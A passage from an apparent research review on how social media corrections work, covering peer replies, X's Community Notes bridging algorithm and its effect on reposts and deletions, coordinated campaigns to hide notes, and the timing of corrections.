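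Explanations may help in other ways. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Some people saw misleading posts with a simple flag, attributed to either experts or the community, and others saw them with a note explaining the problem. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the flags, mainly because of the explanation and not because they trusted community fact-checkers more. The notes also helped people identify misleading posts. But the study tested platform flags and notes, not replies from users, so it doesn't show that "blatant lie" would have worked better with an explanation.

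Evidence might also affect whether people pass a correction on. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Sun and Pan in which 754 participants were more willing to share corrective content when it came from a human or AI fact-check than when it was a simple rebuttal. If people act on that stated willingness, a correction with evidence could reach more bystanders even if it persuades each one no more than a bare denial would.

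### Is a denial enough?

Readers may respond to the presence of a denial below a post and pay little attention to who wrote it or why. This would explain why tone, links and extra comments matter so little, why "I don't think that's true, bro" works, and why miscorrections lower belief about as much as corrections do.

However, it can't be the whole explanation, because people also learn facts from corrections. In the raw milk experiment, the second reply added that pasteurisation stops people getting sick from bacteria. The original meme contained no claim about safety, yet people who saw the replies were less likely to think that raw milk is safe. In the hot bath experiment, the WHO graphic lowered belief that baths raise body temperature, and the effect was nearly as large when the feed contained no false post to correct.

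The hot bath experiment also suggests that facts are most useful when most people don't already know them. The false post claimed that a hot bath prevents COVID-19. Most people already doubted this, so there was little room for improvement, and the graphic did not significantly change the belief. But it did reduce the belief that a hot bath raises body temperature, which only 17.5% of people who saw nothing on the subject thought was probably false.

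A bare denial is therefore probably enough for a small effect, and facts can add to it when readers hold a mistaken belief they have had little reason to question. A better test would put a denial, an explanation and an irrelevant comment under the same posts, and vary whether people read the comment before or after the post.

### How often would people dispute true posts?

If a few words are enough, people can correct a false post without finding a source. They can discredit a true post just as easily, and the style of a reply does little to help readers tell which has happened. In Vraga and Bode's experiment on miscorrections, the mistaken replies also linked to fact-checks. Choi and Ferrara trained several models to tell tweets that opposed false claims from tweets that supported them. The models used 23 features, such as anger, length and number of followers, but not the meaning of the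 text. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much therefore depends on how often people dispute true posts. In *Social Correction on Social Media*, Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked 150 Australian students to judge ten true and ten false claims written as tweets. The students wrote a comment on each claim, disputing it if they thought it was false and endorsing it if they thought it was true, and said whether they would post the comment. They said they would post 323 disputing comments. About 79% of these disputed false claims, and the remaining fifth or so were miscorrections, which disputed true ones.

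The students were more careful about disputing claims than about endorsing them. They would have commented on 21% of the claims they thought were false and 26% of those they thought were true, and they were more confident when they disputed a claim. Only 68% of their endorsements were of true claims. Vithanage and colleagues attribute this caution to reputation, because wrongly accusing someone of spreading a falsehood is more embarrassing than wrongly agreeing with them.

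These figures can replace the made-up ones in the earlier discernment formula. They imply that a student would dispute about 18% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. If one such student read each post and a correction had an effect of 0.12 points, discernment would rise by 0.12 × (0.18 − 0.05), or about 0.02 points, the same as before. But in a feed of 950 true posts and 50 false ones, there would be about 9 corrections and 45 miscorrections.

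The balance changes again when more people read each post. If 20 such students read each one and decided independently, 98% of the false posts would receive at least one objection, but so would more than 60% of the true posts. A bystander would then learn very little from a single objection.

Real-world rates are probably much lower. The students had to write a comment before deciding whether to post it, so most of the effort was already behind them when they decided. Vithanage and colleagues also chose claims that other students had said they would comment on, so the true ones were probably more provocative than most true posts.

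## Who corrects, and how do the people corrected respond?

Outside an experiment, most people who see a false post don't correct it. In January and February 2021, Tang and colleagues surveyed 6,068 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France. About 70% had seen misinformation on social media in the past month. Of those, between 41.5% and 56.3%, depending on the country, had also seen someone else receive a correction. About a quarter had made one themselves, or roughly one in six of all the adults surveyed.

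Even that figure is probably too high. Tang and colleagues expect many people to overestimate how often they correct others, because studies that count corrections on the platforms find far fewer. Answers also depend on the question. In earlier surveys they cite, 11% of British respondents in 2018 recalled correcting someone for sharing inaccurate news. In the United States in March 2020, the figure was 35%, but only among people who had recently seen misinformation about COVID-19.

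### Who speaks up and who holds back

In the four countries, people were more likely to report correcting others if they were younger or better educated, followed more news, or held more extreme political views. As Tang and colleagues point out, people with extreme views are more prone to conspiracy theories, so some of their corrections may be wrong. Older people were less likely to make or see corrections, although American research on the 2016 election found that they shared more fake news.

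Disapproval of correction doesn't seem to hold people back from correcting others. Bode and Vraga found that Americans who corrected others valued the practice no more than those who didn't, and that party and gender made no difference. A campaign to persuade users that correction is worthwhile might therefore change little.

Fear of conflict is a likelier obstacle. In *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a qualitative study in Malaysia, many participants said they ignored misinformation to avoid an argument or because they thought correcting it was futile. Some were willing to act when a loved one was affected or when someone close to them had posted it. The study suggests that Malaysian norms against conflict may play a part, but it also cites British research in which avoiding conflict was a major barrier to correcting claims about COVID-19.

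### Attacks on correctors

People who expect to be attacked for correcting others have some reason to. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) sampled 100 replies to false claims on five contentious topics, including vaccines and supposedly staged mass shootings. Half were in the user's own words, and half invoked Grok, either by citing its verdict or by asking it whether the claim was true. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the corrector, compared with none of the 50 replies that invoked Grok.

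A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but Grok may not be the cause. Caramancion did not assign users to one method or the other, so those who chose Grok may have been more polite or have picked calmer threads. A user who asks "is this true?" also hasn't contradicted anyone. And only attacks on the user counted, so an insult aimed at Grok would not have been counted.

Caramancion included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and the method as described doesn't exclude replies from Grok. A direct correction normally qualifies only if another user answers it, but someone who tags Grok usually gets an answer from Grok. Some corrections in the Grok group may therefore have had no human reply.

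The same rule means that 72% overstates the risk of correcting someone. Suppose 27% of corrections get a reply, in line with the earlier finding that Twitter users ignored 73% of them. If 72% of those drew an attack, the risk would be about 19% per correction (0.27 × 0.72). The real figure could be higher, since the 73% reflects only whether the person corrected replied, and bystanders can be abusive too. It could also be much lower for a less contentious subject, such as an invented quotation about a software library.

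If invoking Grok does protect correctors, more people might be willing to object. But bystanders benefit only when Grok is right, and it was wrong about the video from Yaroslavl.

### What a stranger's reply does to the poster

The best evidence on how posters respond to correction comes from a Twitter field experiment by Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. They selected 2,000 users who had tweeted links to any of 11 political stories that Snopes had rated false. One claimed that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog.

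The researchers created twelve bot accounts that looked like ordinary American men, let them build up a history for about three months, and bought each one 1,000 followers. The bots then replied publicly to the false tweets. In a typical reply, the bot said it was "uncertain about this article", that the article might not be true, and that Snopes had rated the headline false, with a link. Twitter's security measures stopped the experiment after 1,586 replies, of which 1,456 arrived. The researchers randomly assigned the day each user would be corrected, so they could compare users who had just received a correction with users who were still waiting.

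According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the accuracy of the news sources that users retweeted fell by roughly 1% in the 24 hours after they were corrected. The partisan slant of their retweets rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of the language by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

Mosleh and colleagues explain this in terms of attention. People take some time to write a tweet but very little to retweet one, so a distraction should affect retweets more. Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that the public correction made users think about social matters such as embarrassment rather than think harder about accuracy. The effects were slightly larger when the corrector seemed to support the user's own party, which counts against the idea that users were simply lashing out at political opponents.

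The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, since nobody measured what users were paying attention to. A non-significant result for original tweets also doesn't prove that the correction affected them differently from retweets. Embarrassed users might also have retweeted partisan stories to show loyalty to their side. And since the users who were still waiting received no reply, any unexpected challenge from a stranger might have had the same effect. A third group that received a neutral reply would have helped to settle this.

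The sample was also unusual. Everyone in it had shared false political news, and the researchers estimated that about three-quarters were conservative. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer about a software bug has less of their identity at stake and may be more grateful for a correction than these users were.

### Getting the poster to answer

The same experiment tested whether posters respond more to some correctors than to others. Earlier observational studies had found that Twitter users were more likely to answer and accept a correction when they and the corrector followed each other. But people who follow each other may differ from strangers in other ways, so the researchers assigned connections at random. Some bots followed the user and liked three of their tweets a day before correcting them, and others made no contact. The bots also presented themselves as either Democrats or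 Republicans.

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* reports that, without prior contact, users were about as likely to engage with a corrector from their own party as with one from the other party. Engagement meant replying to the correction, liking or retweeting it, or deleting the false tweet. The estimated difference in engagement was 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −6 to 6, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

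Prior contact made more difference, raising engagement by 6.6 percentage points among users who shared the corrector's party. Most of the increase came from users who resisted the correction. Negative engagement rose by 5.2 points and positive engagement by 1.4, but only the rise in negative engagement was significant. The experiment was too small to show that the two effects differed.

The results for opposing parties are less clear. When a bot from the other party had followed the user first, 18% of the corrections failed to arrive, compared with 4% to 6% in the other groups, probably because many users had blocked the bot. In an exploratory analysis, prior contact from a bot from the other party appeared to make the most partisan users less likely to engage.

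A follow-up survey of 1,606 people helps explain why contact works. Participants who imagined a user had followed them and liked their tweets felt more obliged to answer that user, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They felt more obliged whether the message was a correction or a friendly remark about the article. Contact therefore seems to make people answer out of courtesy, without making the correction more convincing.

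The researchers argue that even a hostile reply can be useful, because it starts a conversation that might eventually change the poster's mind. They didn't test whether such conversations change minds, and an angry defence might weaken the correction for bystanders.

### Why a public note gets more posts deleted

Posters respond more constructively to Community Notes. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score reaches 0.4, which requires support from raters who usually disagree. Below that score, only contributors to the programme can see it. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2025) used this threshold to study whether a public note leads posters to delete their posts. It covered 264,600 posts with at least one note, from the summer of 2024 and from January and February 2025. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*,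 posters were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when only contributors could see it.

Simply comparing the two kinds of post would be misleading, because notes that reach the threshold probably tend to be on posts that are more clearly false, and the people who posted them might have deleted them anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which concentrates on notes close to the cutoff. A post whose note scores 0.41 should be much like one whose note scores 0.39, but the public sees only the first note. If deletions jump at 0.40, the display of the note is the likely cause. Using a second statistical method, they also found that public notes led to more deletions.

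The design is most informative about notes near the cutoff, and a note that nearly every rater finds helpful could have a larger effect. The 32% is also a relative increase, so if 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, a public note would raise that to about 13%. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimated a 103% increase in the odds of deletion.

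Gao and colleagues attribute the deletions mainly to reputation and social pressure. Verified users were especially quick to delete, and authors seemed to respond more to people who had already engaged with the post than to those who might see it later. But some authors may have deleted their posts because they learned they were wrong. In the comparison group, only contributors could see the note, so many authors may never have known that anyone had objected.

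In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024) examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts on X. After a note appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong, rose by 16.0%. The effects were stronger for political posts. People who are corrected can therefore face hostility, as correctors do, and might delete a post to escape the replies without accepting the note.

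A stranger's reply puts much less pressure on the poster than a public note does. The reply is one person's opinion in a thread, and the poster can ignore it, or insult or block the person who wrote it. A public note is attached to the post, where later readers will see it, and is harder to dismiss as partisan because people with different views have rated it helpful.

Timing may matter as well. Mosleh and colleagues collected the false tweets over the two months before their experiment began, so many were weeks old when the bots replied. A poster has little reputation to protect on a tweet that few people still read. The two studies also measured different things, so they don't show that notes would have avoided the decline in retweets, or that replies never lead to deletion.

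### Do authors post less misinformation afterwards?

An author may delete a corrected post without becoming more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note. They compared users whose posts had received a public note with users whose similar posts had notes that never became public.

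After one of an account's posts first received a public note, the account's number of original posts barely changed, with an estimated fall of 0.1% and a confidence interval from a 2.7% fall to a 2.6% rise. The number of misleading posts, as judged by a GPT model, did not change significantly either. Users who deleted the corrected post behaved no differently afterwards from those who left it up.

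The most misleading quarter of accounts did publish more after a note, with 10.2% more posts than expected from the comparison group. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but this increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The share of their posts that were misleading did not rise significantly, so these accounts seem to have published more misleading and other posts alike.

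Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Affect Audience and Author Responses?*, found instead that authors posted less after receiving a note. The quality of their posts did not change significantly, and other users engaged with them less. The two studies' findings differ on how much corrected authors post, but neither study found that their posts became more reliable.

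Neither result contradicts the Twitter experiment. Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, which did not change significantly in that experiment either. They left out reposts, where the experiment found the decline.

### Harm to posters, benefit to bystanders

Mosleh said in a statement from University of Exeter (2021) that the experiment "cautions against encouraging people to go around correcting each other online". But the experiment measured only what posters did next, not what anyone else believed after reading the correction, and the experiments on bystanders didn't follow any posters. One correction could both lower readers' belief in a false claim by a tenth of a point and make the poster's retweets slightly worse for a day.

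Readers of the thread benefit from the correction, while the poster's followers see the worse retweets. Whether a correction does more good than harm therefore depends largely on the size of the two audiences. Suppose that 1,000 people read a new post, a quarter of them notice the correction, and the poster has 100 followers. The correction then reaches 250 people, and at most 100 see the retweets. If the post is a month old and only five more people will ever read it, the correction can do very little good, but the poster still receives it and may react badly. Many of the tweets in the experiment were probably closer to the second case, so the experiment is a poor guide to correcting a post that is still spreading.

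Rand suggests that users could instead post general reminders about accuracy, without singling anyone out. In earlier research, he and other colleagues found that neutral reminders improved the quality of the news people shared. A general reminder would spare the poster some embarrassment, but bystanders can't learn from it that a particular quotation is invented.

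## Do crowd-written notes slow the spread of false posts?

In two large studies of X's Community Notes, adding a note to a post reduced its later reposts by 46% and 61%. But most of the sharing is usually over by the time a note appears, so the notes prevented only about 12% to 19% of all the reposts those posts would have received. Most notes also never become public.

### How a note reaches the public

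Twitter (now X) began the programme as Birdwatch in 2021 and opened it to the general public in October 2022. To join, a person needs an account more than six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They earn points when their ratings match a note's final status, and once they have enough points they can write their own notes.

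A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note explaining why. At first only other contributors can see it, and they rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. This rule, known as bridging, is meant to prevent a large group of like-minded people from publishing any note they like.

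X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. Instead, an algorithm infers who tends to disagree with whom from their ratings of many notes. It does this by fitting a model that predicts every rating, which the explainer *Understanding Birdwatch* sets out like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how generous a particular rater is. The two factors represent viewpoint. If people who like one set of notes tend to dislike another, the model places them at the opposite end of a scale from people with the reverse tastes, and it places the notes on the same scale. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor is positive when they are at the same end, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are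 at opposite ends, which lowers it.

The note intercept is a note's remaining appeal after the model accounts for raters' generosity and viewpoint. In the studies of deletion, this helpfulness score had to reach 0.40 before the public saw the note.

Two equally popular notes can get different results. Suppose, for example, that ten people rate each note and eight find it helpful. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the overall mean is 0.3. All the raters are equally generous, with intercepts of zero. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of +1.

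- **A one-sided note.** Eight left-leaning raters like it and two right-leaning raters don't. A note intercept of 0.2 and a note factor of −0.5 fit these ratings exactly. The prediction for a left-leaning rater is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and for a right-leaning rater it is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. The score of 0.2 is below 0.40, so the note stays hidden.
- **A note with support from both sides.** Five raters come from each side, and four of each five like it. Viewpoint explains nothing here, so the note factor is 0. A note intercept of 0.5 gives the right average on both sides (0.3 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8), and X displays the note.

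The real algorithm estimates all these numbers together from a very large set of ratings. It also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a real note would probably need more than ten ratings to score 0.5.

The same rule lets either side block a note. If all five right-leaning raters rejected the second note, the average rating would be 0.8 on the left and 0 on the right, and the note's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. The system relies on the idea that people who usually disagree will seldom agree on a bad correction.

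### Comparing posts with and without notes

Almost all posts get few new reposts after a day or two, so a drop after a note appears is weak evidence by itself that the note slowed the spread. To measure the note's effect, researchers need to estimate how many reposts the post would have received without it.

When X introduced the programme, it randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others. Users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading posts. This was X's own test, and it measured individual behaviour rather than how far posts travelled. The effect on spread could be larger because it builds up along a chain of reposts. If two people in a chain are each 30% less likely to repost, the chance that both repost falls by about half (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51).

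In an outside study, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023. They recorded each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes for three weeks. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of the posts.

For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never became public. They chose the weights so that, until the note appeared, the average closely matched the noted post in views, replies, likes, reposts, the author's follower count and the shape of the repost chains. If the match is good, any later gap between the two is the effect of the note.

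| Outcome | Estimate without a note | Actual number with a note | Change after the note appeared | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% |

*Averages per noted post, 48 hours after the note appeared, from Slaughter and colleagues.*

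The last two columns differ so much because notes arrive late. Of the 2,234 reposts the average post would have received without a note, about 1,670 had already happened when the note appeared. The note prevented 259 of the remaining 560 or so, which is 46% of those reposts but only 11.6% of the total.

The figures in the table come from the September 2025 journal article, for which the journal published a correction, *Correction for Slaughter et al*, in March 2026. The first preprint, *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, reported falls of 45.7% in reposts and 43.5% in likes in February 2025.

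### A larger study with a bigger effect

For *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected 237,180 English-language posts with proposed notes, from October 2022 to June 2024, and counted each post's reposts over its first 36 hours. They paired posts that had a public note with posts that didn't, matching them on features such as the author's followers and the topic. Their main estimate is based on 40,900 of the posts.

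The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in reposts of the noted posts with the change in reposts of the matched posts. Suppose reposts of the noted posts fell from 100 an hour before the note to 20 an hour after it, while reposts of the matched posts fell from 100 to 50 over the same hours. Without the note, reposts of the noted posts would presumably have fallen to 50 too, so the effect of the note is the drop from 50 to 20, or 60%.

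The estimated effect was 61.2%, with a 99% confidence interval from 60.8% to 61.7%. It grew from 36.3% in the first hour after the note appeared to 67.4% in the twelfth.

Over the first 36 hours as a whole, the average reduction in reposts was 14.9%. Chuai and colleagues also report 1,792 reposts per post against a predicted 2,222, a reduction of 19%. The two percentages probably differ because the 14.9% is an average of the percentages for individual posts, which gives an obscure post as much weight as a viral one. The 19% is more comparable to the 11.6% from Slaughter and colleagues, who also divided one average by another.

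Most of the gap between 46% and 61% seems to come from the different periods studied. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, the 2024 preprint of the research by Chuai and colleagues, estimated a fall of only about 25% in each of the first two months after the public roll-out, but 70.5% by the end of the study. For the four months that Slaughter and colleagues covered, the preprint's monthly estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%, close to the 46.1% that Slaughter and colleagues found. Chuai and colleagues suggest that notes became more effective partly because they began to arrive sooner.

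### Could something else explain the fall?

Both studies compare posts that displayed a note with posts whose proposed notes didn't win enough support to be shown. A note might fail because the post was accurate, or because the post had a loyal audience that rated the note down and would have kept sharing the post anyway. The comparison could then exaggerate the effect of notes. Slaughter and colleagues checked for this by using only posts whose hidden notes had scored highly, and their conclusions did not change. They also treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier than it did and found no effect in that hour, as expected if the two groups of posts were well matched. Chuai and colleagues also found no effect in their own placebo test.

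Neither check fully rules out the effect of outside news. If a newspaper debunks a claim, raters may find it easier to agree on a note just as other users learn from the newspaper that the claim is false. Some of the fall in reposts would then be due to the newspaper's report. But this could hardly explain the whole effect, since such reports would have to appear at about the right moment for thousands of posts, and X's randomised test doesn't have this problem.

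X could also have caused the fall in spread by showing noted posts to fewer people. Chuai and colleagues rule this out because X's published recommendation code contains no penalty for posts with notes, and conclude that users changed their behaviour. That seems to explain how the fall begins, but the algorithm could still magnify it if it recommends a post less once fewer people like and repost it.

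Slaughter and colleagues also point out that some users may still agree with a noted post but no longer want to say so in public. The studies treat posts as false or misleading because note writers labeled them that way, without checking each claim independently. A mistaken note would probably slow a true post too, given how well miscorrections worked in the experiments on replies.

### Who stops sharing

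Notes seem to discourage reposting more among people who receive a post through someone else's repost than among the author's own followers. Slaughter and colleagues reconstructed the chains along which posts travelled and found that the longest chain averaged 15.87 reposts with a note, compared with an estimated 16.61 without one. The difference is small, but larger than the researchers would have expected from the fall in reposts alone.

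Chuai and colleagues found the same pattern by looking at who reposted about 3,100 of the posts. Notes reduced reposts by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among people who had. The effect was also weaker for posts by verified users and by accounts with many followers. A politician with a devoted audience can therefore expect to lose a large share of reposts to a note, but a smaller share than an unknown account would.

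The politics of the person reposting made almost no difference, with reductions of 62.5% among left-leaning users and 62.6% among right-leaning users. People who had often been exposed to misinformation responded about as much as people who hadn't. Bridging selects notes that both sides can accept, so these results don't show that right-leaning users would respond equally well to a note that only left-leaning raters liked.

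Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and by 41.8% on left-leaning ones. They had reason to expect the opposite, because Republicans are less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful. They warn that such comparisons are only associations, since left- and right-leaning posts may differ in other ways.

The same warning applies to their findings about style. Notes that a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47.4% fall in later reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade reading level. Notes of two or three sentences did slightly better than shorter or longer ones. Simple wording may make notes more effective, or simple notes may tend to appear on posts that are easy to refute.

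The evidence conflicts on whether notes slow posts with images or video more than text-only posts. Slaughter and colleagues found a larger effect for posts with a single image (50.7%) than for posts with only text (37.9%). Chuai and colleagues are inconsistent, reporting a smaller effect for posts with media in their results section but a larger one in their discussion.

### Most notes never appear

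All of these estimates describe posts on which X displayed a note, but most posts that someone tries to correct never display one. In the 2024 preprint, only 10.1% of notes became public. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) similarly found that more than 90% of notes are never published (Fortune, 2025).

The share of posts that get a public note is somewhat higher than the share of notes that are made public, because contributors often write several notes on one post. The share of posts was 16.9% in the data from Slaughter and colleagues and about 15% in the data from Chuai and colleagues.

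Some notes should stay hidden because they are wrong or partisan, or because they repeat a better note on the same post. A few prolific accounts also lower the share of notes that become public. The most productive English-language contributor in DDIA's data was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams. It submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which 3.1%, or over 1,300, became public. Many of the hidden ones may have been accurate warnings that too few people rated.

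A better measure of coverage would be the share of false posts that got a note. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't calculate this because they would have needed every post on X and a reliable way to identify the misleading ones. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, did it on a small scale for Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in 2024. In its sample, 10% of the false claims with high engagement received a visible note. Rumours move quickly during hurricanes and facts are scarce, so coverage may be better for slower subjects.

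Low coverage might also make readers too trusting of posts without a note. Altay and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover with replies, but Slaughter and colleagues could not test for it with notes.

### Why the roll-out had no visible effect

An earlier study by Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, seems to contradict these results. It found no evidence that introducing Community Notes significantly reduced likes or retweets of misleading tweets.

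The later studies measured what happened to a post once it had a public note. The roll-out study instead measured whether misleading tweets as a group received less engagement once the feature existed, and it included tweets whose notes the public never saw.

The later figures imply that the roll-out would have a very small effect on total reposts. If 15% of the posts have a public note, and those posts lose 14.9% of their reposts, the average loss across all the posts is about 2% (0.15 × 14.9%). Posts with public notes tend to attract more reposts than the others, so total reposts would fall by somewhat more than this, but still by only a few per cent.

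Even that figure is too high for the months just after the roll-out, when notes reduced later reposts by about 25% instead of 61%. If the loss over a post's whole life was proportionally smaller, it would have been about 6%, and the average across all the posts would have been about 1%. A before-and-after comparison would be unlikely to detect an effect that small, because engagement can easily change by more than that for other reasons. For example, Elon Musk bought Twitter three weeks after the American roll-out and soon changed much about how it worked.

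Chuai and colleagues explain the earlier result in much the same way, saying the overall effect was smaller in the programme's early phases and has since grown. Their 14.9% is the average effect for posts that received a public note, although they call it "system-wide". The average effect across all false posts on X must be much smaller, because those include posts without notes and posts whose notes stayed hidden.

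### Notes that disappear

X keeps collecting ratings after it displays a note, so it can later stop showing the note. According to the 2024 preprint, notes that became public tended to stay public.

Some notes disappear after organised campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review described one that Columbia University's Tow Center had investigated. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B injections. A note refuting the claim became public about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about 24 hours the note was no longer public. The Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another one made similar requests.

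The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the note to fail. Only those who were also contributors could rate it, and nobody outside X knows how many did. But under the formula, such a campaign could work without outnumbering the note's supporters. It would only need enough ratings from the organisers' side to make the note look one-sided, as in the example where five right-leaning raters lowered a score from 0.5 to 0.1.

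X has since tried to make this harder. Social Media Today reported in 2025 that the system now looks for suspicious correlations between contributors and treats coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user. In its own statement, X promises only to stop such ratings from helping notes become public. It doesn't mention ratings that push notes down, the kind Shadow of Ezra asked for.

### Where bridging works badly

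Honest disagreement among raters can keep a note hidden as effectively as a campaign can. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that this problem is built into the system. A false claim about an election is likely to divide raters by party, so a note on it gets a large note factor and a low intercept, however good its evidence. A note on a fake photograph of a shark on a flooded motorway can easily reach an intercept of 0.40 because the photograph does not divide raters.

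If X lowered the cut-off or required less agreement, more notes would appear on political posts, but ISD warns that overall confidence in the programme might decline. People may trust notes partly because they rarely see one they object to. Left- and right-leaning users might also stop responding equally, since their equal response comes from notes that had already gained support from both sides.

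This result is mixed for model fabrications. An invented quotation from a software developer or a wrong location for a video doesn't obviously favor a political side, so raters from both sides could agree that it is false. A fabricated statistic about immigration would be much harder to get a note on, even if it were just as easy to disprove.

### Newer versions, on X and elsewhere

The field studies end in June 2024, and X has changed the system since then. It began piloting a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, after critics complained that notes were too slow, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all notes visible to the public, Indicator reported. Faster notes should prevent a larger share of reposts, but no study on the scale of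 the earlier ones has measured the effect of the new system.

Other platforms have adopted the idea. YouTube began testing notes in the United States in 2024. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and use notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead. TikTok launched a version called Footnotes in the United States later that year.

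Meta's system works much like X's. Meta publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, according to its *Community Notes* page. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account that is more than six months old and in good standing.

Whether Meta's users are better off depends on what the notes replaced. Chuai and colleagues cite Meta's claim that labelling fact-checked posts and showing them to fewer people cut later sharing by about 80%, more than the 61.2% they found for notes on X, which doesn't reduce the reach of noted posts. But the 80% is Meta's own figure, for different posts on a different platform, and it includes the effect of reduced reach as well as correction. Meta's internal data suggested that labels on false election posts cut sharing by only about 8% over a post's whole life, less than the 14.9% for notes.

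It is also unclear whether notes would work as well on Facebook as on X. People on Facebook see many posts from friends and relatives, and notes on X had less effect on people who already knew the post's author. The difference was only about ten percentage points, but it could be larger on Facebook, because "knowing" an author on X often means only having replied to a stranger once or twice.

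## How soon must a correction arrive?

The answer depends on whether the aim is to change what one reader remembers or to stop a post from spreading. A reader can learn from a correction that comes after the false claim, and may remember the correction better for having read the claim first. To slow a post's spread, though, a correction has to come within hours.

### What a reader remembers a week later

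Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, ran two experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants read 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

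Tags shown after the headline worked best, reducing the number of headlines that people misjudged a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline made little difference, as errors rose by 6.6% in one experiment and fell by 5.7% in the other.

These percentages combine true and false headlines, but peer correction mostly concerns false ones. For false headlines alone, tags lowered belief by 0.12 points when shown after the headline and by 0.08 when shown alongside it, a difference that was not significant. Much of the later tags' advantage came from "true" tags, which raised belief in true headlines more when people read them after the headline, and a reply that calls a post false can't have that effect. The clearer result for peer correction is that a warning before the claim did not significantly lower belief in false headlines, while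 a correction during or after it did.

Brashier and colleagues use the result to test two explanations of continued influence, the effect a false claim still has on people's reasoning after they have read its correction. The first is that people resist changing their minds. If so, a warning in advance should work best, because they have no belief to revise yet, but it worked worst. The second is that people store both the claim and the correction, and later forget the correction. A tag that follows a judgement acts as feedback, like the answer to a quiz question, and people tend to remember feedback, especially when it surprises them.

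In these experiments, "afterwards" meant seconds later, and everyone saw the tag. The result therefore doesn't justify delaying a correction for several hours, since many readers would have moved on and would never see it. Brashier and colleagues also expect the advantage to shrink when people scroll without judging what they read, because they may have no first impression for the feedback to correct. Replies already come at roughly the right time for memory, because people usually read the post first.

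### How corrected beliefs fade

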